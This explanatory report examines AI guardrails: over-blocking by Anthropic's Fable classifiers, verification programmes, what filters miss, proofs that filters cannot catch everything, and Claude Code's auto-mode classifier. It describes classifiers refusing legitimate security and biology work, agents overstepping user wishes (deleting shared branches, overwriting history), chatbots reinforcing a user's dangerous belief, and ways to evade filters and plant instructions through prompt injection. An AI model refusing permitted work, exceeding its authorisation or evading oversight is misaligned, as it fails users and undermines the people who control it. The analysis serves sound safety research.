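The same classifier could therefore flag one exchange in 2,000 and one session in 20. Anthropic did not state how many exchanges a typical session contained, so outsiders cannot convert one rate into the other.

The figure is also an average over every kind of user. If sessions on biology and security made up 4% of the total and nearly all of them triggered a fallback, the average could still be below 5%. A virologist might therefore see fallbacks in most sessions, while someone who used Fable 5 to edit essays might never see one.

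Security researchers who defend systems for a living, and whose work Anthropic said it wanted to support, reported that Fable's safeguards blocked legitimate requests. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security unit, as saying that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, told TechCrunch that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so blocking it was a false positive by the company's own standard. These complaints don't show how often legitimate requests are blocked, since people whose requests go through have little reason to post about it.

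Anthropic had promoted the new model as a tool for drug discovery, but questions in some areas, including biological and chemical research and cybersecurity, would go to an older model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that there was also a swift backlash among AI researchers when this emerged.

The strictness did provide some protection. In an internal test reported by SC Media, an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts at offensive cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and the test couldn't measure how much of the improvement would have remained with a smaller safety margin.

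### The stricter cyber classifier of July

Three days after the launch, the United States government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

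Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got only into the safety margin and that the work was routine defence. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

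If Anthropic's account is right, programmers now faced more interruptions so that Fable 5 would withhold something weaker models would still provide. The company has an interest in playing down a failure of its safeguards, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic developed the new classifier while working with the government to resolve the dispute, and it probably helped to get the model back into use, a benefit that calculations of missed attacks don't include. The pressure to tighten the safeguards in July therefore came at least as much from a government's reaction to one report as from new evidence of danger.

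### The biology revision of August

On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday matters such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology, and that clinicians would also get more help. Fable 5 would now be much more likely to handle the warfarin question itself.

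For this revision, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how often the classifier missed such research. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

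Anthropic defended the broad launch by saying that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. That is a fair argument for people who use Fable 5 outside biology, but the early release brought biologists little. After the August revision, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

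Legitimate and harmful requests in those fields can be hard to distinguish. Anthropic points out that researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. When someone asks how to isolate such a compound, a classifier may have no way to determine what they intend to do with it.

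### What the later reductions measure

Anthropic's descriptions of its progress switch between fallbacks and false positives. In August, the 85% reduction referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both figures could be right only if fallbacks on these harmless requests fell in the same proportion as all biology-related fallbacks, which is unlikely because the revision was supposed to keep blocking dual-use research.

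The cybersecurity figure has the same problem. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, it claimed 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users in another. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Suppose a classifier used to intervene 100 times, 50 on vulnerability searches that the policy prohibited and 50 by mistake. If the developer permits the searches and corrects 10 of the mistakes, interventions fall by 60% but mistakes fall by only 20%. Both changes benefit users, but only correcting the mistakes makes the classifier more accurate.

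Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, according to Help Net Security. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared had prevented little harm. It is also possible that the safeguards became weaker in ways Anthropic's tests did not detect.

Benchmark scores for Fable and the less restricted Mythos also indicate how much over-blocking reduces performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks in which the safeguards intervene. Because the tests differ, these scores don't show that the effect of over-blocking has fallen from five points to less than one. They also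 measure only finished tasks, so they don't reflect time a user loses to a blocked request before succeeding.

### What outside tests can add

All of these rates come from Anthropic, and outsiders don't see the traffic behind them. But outsiders can send a guardrail harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, and count the refusals. Two earlier collections, XSTest and OR-Bench, use this method, and recent tests of guard models use a similar one.

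The resulting rates are far higher than Anthropic's. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen model wrongly refused 26% of Wang and colleagues' borderline prompts. On Yu and colleagues' more general test sets, existing guards wrongly flagged 9% to 19% of safe answers. Both teams were independent of the developers whose guards they tested, but they had a stake in the results because they were comparing those guards with their own.

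A test of this kind doesn't predict how often ordinary users will run into the guard. If 1 in 500 real requests is as ambiguous as the test prompts, and a guard wrongly flags a quarter of those and almost none of the rest, its overall false positive rate is

1/500 × 0.25 = 0.05%

The same guard can thus have a rate of 25% on a difficult test and 0.05% in production. The test is still useful for comparing two guards, or for checking whether a new version handles previously troublesome cases better. Estimating how many people a guard affects also requires knowing how common those cases are, which usually only the operator knows.

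Errors also tend to fall on particular groups. If 1% of a product's users work in security, send as many messages as anyone else and receive all of the wrongful flags, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the guard wrongly interrupts 5% of their exchanges and none of anyone else's.

Location and language can have a similar effect. In the Taiwanese test described earlier, most of Qwen3Guard's false positives were on political topics. A guard trained on one society's sense of what is suspicious may work reliably there but wrongly flag legitimate requests elsewhere. A fair comparison requires the same questions in each language, labelled by people who know local norms. Otherwise, a higher flag rate could come from more sensitive questions or stricter annotators.

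### Verified access for professionals

When a penetration tester's requests look exactly like an attacker's, better classifiers won't help. Developers therefore check who the person is beforehand and relax the classifiers for that account. Anthropic previously offered one level of access for security work, and on 6 October 2026 it introduced three. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

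| Level | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
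| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews these with the US government |

Anthropic still prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It also warns that the safeguards may block approved users from doing permitted work while the company refines them, so verification reduces false positives but does not eliminate them.

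The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. These security measures make sense because a verified account would be worth stealing. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.

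The life sciences programme took longer to start. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic expected to admit some researchers within weeks. By late August, it had enrolled its first participants, but other biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to the Opus models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and by November researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2. For most of that period, a biologist outside the first group had no approved way to use Anthropic's best model for legitimate professional work.

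techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) sets out the main objections. The developer had asked Claude Code to look for simple security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a single-line fix before the safeguards stopped it. He objected that seeking approval meant waiting several business days, handing over a passport or other ID, and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of success.

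The objection about delay is strongest for small jobs. Two days is a reasonable wait for a security team that will use the access for a year, but hardly for someone who needs to change one line. Anthropic says that nobody needs verification to patch a known issue. If the safeguards blocked the fix itself, that was an error under Anthropic's own rules, and the author should not have needed to apply. But he also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against his service, and confirming that is closer to the work that requires Anthropic's approval.

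Anthropic says that a contractor, Persona, holds the images of identity documents, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. This limits who handles a passport scan, but the contractor could still leak it, which was the author's worry.

Some companies have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and answers. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded these companies from the programme. Developers who use Claude through the programming tool Cursor lose this protection for requests to the cyber-verified models, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*. Under the October rules, a company that is already exempt from retention for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work, so the blog post overstates the problem. Everyone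 else has to accept retention, which Anthropic uses to look for misuse. Anthropic has also said that data retained from its most capable models helps it find false positives, so the people most worried about confidentiality are being asked to supply some of the evidence that would reduce wrongful blocks. Anthropic is developing a system that would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead.

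The author's last objection is that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use models without safeguards. He eventually proved and fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. His objection is a good argument against blocking this task, since a freely available model could do it and Anthropic itself classes finding such flaws as low-risk. It is a much weaker argument against blocking work that only the strongest models can do, because attackers have no substitute for those models.

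## What do guardrails miss, and can any outside check catch everything?

A guardrail can block a lot of legitimate work and still let harmful exchanges through. Some misses happen because a classifier underestimates how severe the content is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says this was usually why ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds. Adjusting thresholds does little for other misses. The classifier may have no category for the harm, the evidence may lie outside the text it reads, or the text may be in a form it wasn't trained to judge. Sometimes the classifier correctly flags the harm, but nobody acts on the result.

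### Harms outside the categories

OpenAI's first protections for people in distress focused on acute self-harm. The company gives the example of a user who enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. Driving in that state could kill someone, but a self-harm classifier is unlikely to flag the message because it expresses no wish to die and asks for nothing forbidden. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. It planned to update GPT-5 to explain the risk and recommend rest. Changing the model makes sense here because a sensible answer would help this user more than blocking the reply.

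A developer may also prohibit something but enforce the rule weakly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who contributed to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, said his team needed about five hours to defeat one model's safeguards against a narrow range of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. One explanation in the institute's report is that developers may build an extra monitoring model for only one category. The institute's testers also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests even when the testers made no attempt to get around the safeguards.

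### Harm spread over several conversations

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they intend to kill themselves, then opens a new chat the next day and asks about the dose of a medicine. A check that receives only the second chat gets much the same text as it would from the pharmacy's customer. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make its safeguards work across conversations. It had also found that the safeguards could weaken within a single long conversation. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violated its training.

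Weak signals can add up to strong evidence, which a check loses if it starts afresh each time. Suppose one user in 2,500 is in danger, and a certain kind of remark is twice as common among those users as among everyone else. One such remark raises the probability of danger from 0.04% to 0.08%, which is too little to act on. If a user makes ten of them and they are independent, each one doubles the odds:

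odds = (1 / 2,499) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

Odds of 0.41 correspond to a probability of 29%. One person's remarks are never fully independent, so the real probability would be lower, but still far above 0.08%. But to combine the remarks, the company has to keep and link records of private conversations, including those of the 2,499 users who are in no danger.

### Intent and authorisation

A classifier that reads only the text can't tell a hired penetration tester from a criminal who sends the same request, so it has to block both or allow both.

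This may be one reason why safeguards vary so much between subjects. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers can more easily safeguard a subject with few harmless uses, since they lose less by restricting it. Its testers often found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to defeat than those against biological misuse. Strict limits on help with dangerous pathogens inconvenience a fairly small group of researchers, while equally strict limits on help with computer security would affect a large share of programmers.

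OpenAI tells users that some requests about cybersecurity or biology may go through an additional automated check, and that a notice about this check does not in itself mean they have broken a rule. A second check can examine the content more carefully, but it can't show whether the owner of a computer system agreed to have it tested. The developer needs information from outside the conversation for that, such as the verified identities Anthropic asks security professionals to provide.

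### Unfamiliar languages and formats

The institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to misuse if the user converses with it in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor cannot interpret. It gives no figures, but Google found a similar weakness when it applied some of its probes, trained on short prompts, to very long ones.

Average scores can hide such a gap. Suppose a guard misses 5% of harmful requests in English and 60% in a language that makes up only 2% of the test set. Its overall miss rate looks respectable:

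0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60% = 6.1%

People who speak the second language get much weaker protection. Someone who wants restricted help can also choose which language to use, so the 60% matters more than the average for deliberate misuse.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the flags that allegedly led to nothing

Adam Raine, after whom legislators named California's SB 1119, had used ChatGPT for months when he died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent, and that the results showed a worsening crisis.

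| Allegation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages that scored above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages that scored above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week by April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last image he uploaded | 0% |
| Conversations that OpenAI's systems stopped | None |

The parents' *First Amended Complaint* repeats these figures, but this is not independent confirmation because both documents come from the same side. The first three figures also show how much the number of flagged messages depends on the threshold. Of the 377 messages, 196 scored 50% or less, and a threshold of 90% would have flagged only 23.

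The timing of the scores also matters. The parents describe them as OpenAI's own records, made in real time, but the passage with the figures doesn't explain how their lawyers obtained them. If someone ran the saved messages through OpenAI's moderation tool after Adam's death, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected, not that its systems had raised 377 flags at the time.

The parents add that, according to OpenAI, the tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure is a poor measure of how well a guardrail works on ordinary traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts they sampled, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 99.96% of the time.

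According to the parents, OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, but it chose not to do so for suicide and self-harm. But on the day they sued, OpenAI said that it did automatically block responses that its classifiers found contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. Blocking a response doesn't by itself involve a person. OpenAI did send conversations about plans to harm other people to human reviewers, who could ban the account or, if the threat was serious and imminent, tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to protect users' privacy.

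OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the transcripts to the court under seal. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the chatbot and pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very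 way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The 100 referrals and the 377 flags could both be real. OpenAI builds referrals to crisis services into the model's behaviour, so ChatGPT can recommend help many times without any flag reaching a person. The referrals are relevant to whether ChatGPT encouraged Adam, but they don't settle whether OpenAI should have acted on the flags. Whatever its legal merit, the misuse argument doesn't settle that either, because guardrails exist largely for users who ask for things the terms forbid.

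The number of flags alone is a crude basis for action. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a person who sent 20,000 harmless messages would be flagged about 20 times, and the parents say that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. But someone who read a few of the flagged messages could probably tell a novelist or an unlucky heavy user from a teenager in danger. Repeated flags are therefore a good reason for human review, even when they don't justify closing an account automatically.

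OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that a court had combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one California proceeding. Families have continued to make similar allegations. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a death in April 2026. The parents say OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations or restrict users but failed to intervene.

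### Models that run without any surrounding checks

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and decide which checks to install. The pharmacy could benefit by running an open-weight model on its own computers, adding a guard model and writing its own policy. But someone who wants restricted answers can leave the guard model out.

Trained-in refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are published, because basic techniques can remove them cheaply, according to the AI Security Institute. The developer also can't repair a weakness in copies that other people already have, whereas a company that hosts its own model can replace a faulty classifier for every user at once.

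A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but it says it is unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice.

### Why no program can judge every text by its meaning

Some researchers argue that no amount of engineering can close all of these gaps. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, treat a filter as a function:

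f(x) = x if x is in P, and x′ otherwise

P is the set of permitted texts, and x′ is a permitted replacement such as "I am unable to answer". A string filter defines P by wording, which a program can check. The paper is mainly about filters that define P by meaning.

Their first argument concerns computer programs, which language models can write. Rice's theorem establishes that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any calculation A that might run for ever, we could write a program that carries out A and then deletes a file. This program deletes the file if and only if A finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether A finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can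 do this for every calculation.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. They point to virus detection as evidence that judging a program's behaviour is hard in practice too. The theorem rules out a checker with no false negatives and no false positives, but it allows one that never misses a harmful program, as long as that checker rejects every program it can't prove harmless.

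Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It starts from the requirement that a filter that forbids a text must also forbid any coded version the recipient can decode. If the model can apply any code a user describes, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows, then any harmless text could be the coded form of a forbidden one. The filter can then meet the requirement only by forbidding everything or permitting everything.

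That requirement is far stricter than any real guardrail needs to meet. A soup recipe is the coded form of a forbidden text under some code, but nobody has reason to suspect this unless the code appears in the conversation. An exchange classifier can check the request as well as the answer, and an operator can refuse to deliver text that the check can't interpret, although this would also block people with honest uses for encryption. Glukhov and colleagues reply that working out what a user's instructions will produce can itself require running the model. Their argument shows that checking the output alone can't guarantee that everything is caught, but not how often a check on the whole exchange would fail.

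The attack in the third argument needs no code. A user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assemble them into something the filter would have blocked. This defeats even a filter that checks only wording, because the forbidden text never passes through it. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, which favours experts over novices, though the paper notes that the model might supply that plan too.

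Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring to reduce risks that nobody can eliminate. Developers now do some of this. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that uses GPT-5 gets errors and a warning if its requests repeatedly reach high risk levels. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. Counting flagged requests can expose a persistent attacker, but it misses someone whose individual requests all look harmless.

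### A filter with much less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit, which depends on how much computation the filter can afford. Their main theorem concerns input checks and makes four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Its developers can try out prompts on the model while they train the filter, but the filter can't inspect the model's internals when it is in use.
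- There is a very large variety of innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that creating the puzzle is quick but opening it takes a set amount of computation. In a design from 1996, opening the puzzle means calculating

s = a^(2^t) mod N

To solve the puzzle, a computer starts with the number a and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. Every squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't help. If one squaring takes a microsecond and t is a billion, the calculation takes about 17 minutes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers assume, but haven't proved, that nobody without the primes can do the same.

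Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues show that for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on the many ways people can word an innocent prompt. The choice of wording can carry hidden data without making the prompt look unusual, and in the proof the data form a time-lock puzzle with a harmful instruction inside. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the puzzle, runs long enough to solve it, and follows the instruction. The filter can't run that long, and it can't detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

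An ordinary chatbot doesn't search a user's choice of words for puzzles, and the authors accept that their model may be contrived, but they argue that flaws that once seemed artificial have later caused serious losses. In 2016, an attacker exploited such a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain and took more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to promise that an input check will catch everything. But it doesn't help us estimate how often real checks fail, because the theorem concerns prompts designed to be undetectable. Most careless or impulsive requests for harmful content are unlikely to be like this, and a filter could catch 99% of them without contradicting the proof.

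An output check might still catch what the input check let through, since the model has to solve the puzzle before it can give the harmful answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem on the limits of output checks, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies to answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a complicated plan for cutting a company's costs that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They agree that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

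Activation probes also fall outside the main theorem. A probe reads the model's activations, so it could in principle detect the instruction after the model has solved the puzzle. However, a model built to help attackers might also produce misleading activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. This conclusion is strongest for guardrails that only read text, and it leaves open how much a check with access to the internals could achieve.

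A developer could also drop the first assumption and use a filter as powerful as the model. The authors object that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and once they had, they could use it instead of the untrusted model. A cascade doesn't avoid the problem, because its first check, which uses less compute, decides which exchanges reach the powerful one.

### Raising the cost of misuse

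Developers can accept all of these proofs and still consider guardrails worthwhile. A check that can't stop every attacker may make misuse so much work that many people give up, and may delay others until society is better prepared.

The AI Security Institute tested how long it takes to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but some results from 2026 also suggest that a strong safeguard can take a skilled attacker many hours to defeat. In Anthropic's tests of its probe and classifier, for example, the one serious failure took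 30 hours to find.

The institute has nevertheless defeated the safeguards of every system in its report, and its methods extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A well-funded group can easily afford seven hours of expert work. A universal method also needs to be found only once, so seven hours spread over 100 questions comes to about four minutes per question. If the finder shares the method, other people can use it without repeating the work. Attacks continue to take substantial effort only if the developer finds and fixes the weakness quickly, and the institute counts faster repair among the reasons for recent progress.

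More capable models don't automatically resist misuse better. In a public competition the institute helped to analyse, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. The institute attributes most of the difference in safeguards to how much effort developers put into them. How hard an attack is therefore depends on which company's model the attacker chooses, and attackers will presumably choose a poorly defended one if it is capable enough.

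This also limits how long a guardrail can delay misuse. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious users being able to exploit it in practice. Citing outside data from 2025, it put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. If a dangerous skill follows the same schedule, even perfect guardrails on every closed model would delay its free release by only four to eight months. That may be enough time to repair many software flaws before attackers can find them with an open model, but preparing for a new biological threat could take much longer.

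Making a guardrail harder to bypass only helps against people who are trying to bypass it. It does nothing for someone in a crisis, who may be harmed by a single bad answer to an ordinary question. The proofs about hidden puzzles and coded texts hardly matter in such a case. OpenAI can extend its protections to more kinds of distress and decide who will review repeated flags without first building a filter that catches everything.

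## What changes when the model acts through tools?

Suppose the pharmacy gives its assistant tools to look up prescriptions, change them and message the clinic. A customer asks it to tidy up her mother's warfarin record, and it replies, "I've updated the prescription." An output check would pass that reply whether the tool call had corrected a misspelt name or doubled the daily dose. If the dose had been doubled, blocking the reply would not restore the old one.

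The customer in this example isn't asking for anything restricted, so a check for harmful requests would find nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further than the user would approve, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last in practice. It has recorded a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches, which are separate lines of work on a program.

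Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an agent will read. It can work because the model processes the user's request, web pages and files as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence in a file may influence it much as a user's command would. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues argue in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that most guardrails moderate what chatbots say and neglect such attacks on agents with access to private data.

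An agent also keeps going after each action. If x is the initial context, aₜ the action at step t and oₜ the result that the tool returns, then

aₜ ~ M(aₜ | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

A guardrail can intervene between two stretches of generation, after the model has written the action aₜ and before any software carries it out. If the guardrail blocks the action, its refusal usually replaces the observation oₜ, and the model reads it before choosing the next action.

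### Permission rules, classifiers and monitors

Developers can control an agent's actions in several ways, and most products combine them.

| Control | What it judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | The type of tool or command | Treats routine and harmful uses of a tool alike |
| Classifier at the tool call | One proposed action, with some context | Can misjudge what the user authorised |
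| Monitor over a sequence | Many actions together | May respond after the harm is done |
| Sandbox, an isolated environment | Nothing; it limits what any action can reach | Gets in the way of work that needs outside access |

The pharmacy could let its assistant look up records freely but require a pharmacist to approve every change. This works if the pharmacist reads each request. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and users accepted 93% of its requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably safe, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to consider plans more carefully than individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

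A monitor that checks a sequence of actions can catch harm that it would miss by checking each action alone. Exporting a list of patients and emailing a supplier may each be routine for a pharmacy, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking medical data.

### What auto mode's classifier reads

In early 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The agent can read and search files without this check, and it can also edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review the changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Auto mode suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since the most dangerous commands could otherwise skip the classifier.

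The classifier is a language model, initially Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the software removes everything else Claude wrote and everything the tools returned.

Anthropic withholds Claude's own text from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. Anthropic also withholds tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send a project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it.

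The classifier doesn't receive Claude's messages or the tool results, so if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing alternatives. When the classifier also received the messages and results, it did worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

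By August, Anthropic had added some context to the classifier's input, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. Software can look these facts up, so they help the classifier judge an action's effects without exposing it to the agent's arguments.

The written policy has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending data to a service the user never mentioned. Under the policy, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not give the agent permission to act.

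Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The second agent receives the first one's instruction as if a user had written it, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task at handover and the second agent's full list of actions before the results go back.

A separate probe screens tool results before the agent reads them. If it flags text as possible planted instructions, it adds a warning to the agent's context and leaves the text in place. The warning works only if the agent heeds it, whereas the agent can't run an action that the classifier has blocked.

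### How often auto mode is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick check that outputs a single yes-or-no token and leans towards blocking. If this check would block an action, the same model evaluates it again, writing out its reasoning before the decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
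|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The written reasoning removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks, but it also lets through about 11% of the overreaching actions that the quick check had caught. Like a change of threshold, it reduces one type of error and increases the other, although here the reduction in false positives is large.

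A rate of 0.4% is low for one action but not for a long session. If 200 harmless actions reach the classifier and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Wrongly blocking an action usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and it often finds one. The same error rate would be intolerable if every flag stopped the whole session.

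The 17% matters more but is less certain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

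Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it further chances. If an agent kept proposing dangerous actions and the classifier missed each with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one of three got through would be

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

This is a pessimistic case, because an agent that follows its instructions won't keep trying. Auto mode guards against repeated attempts by handing control to the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process.

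### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It based the decision partly on a study of 1,053 paid testers, who saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's performance didn't decline.

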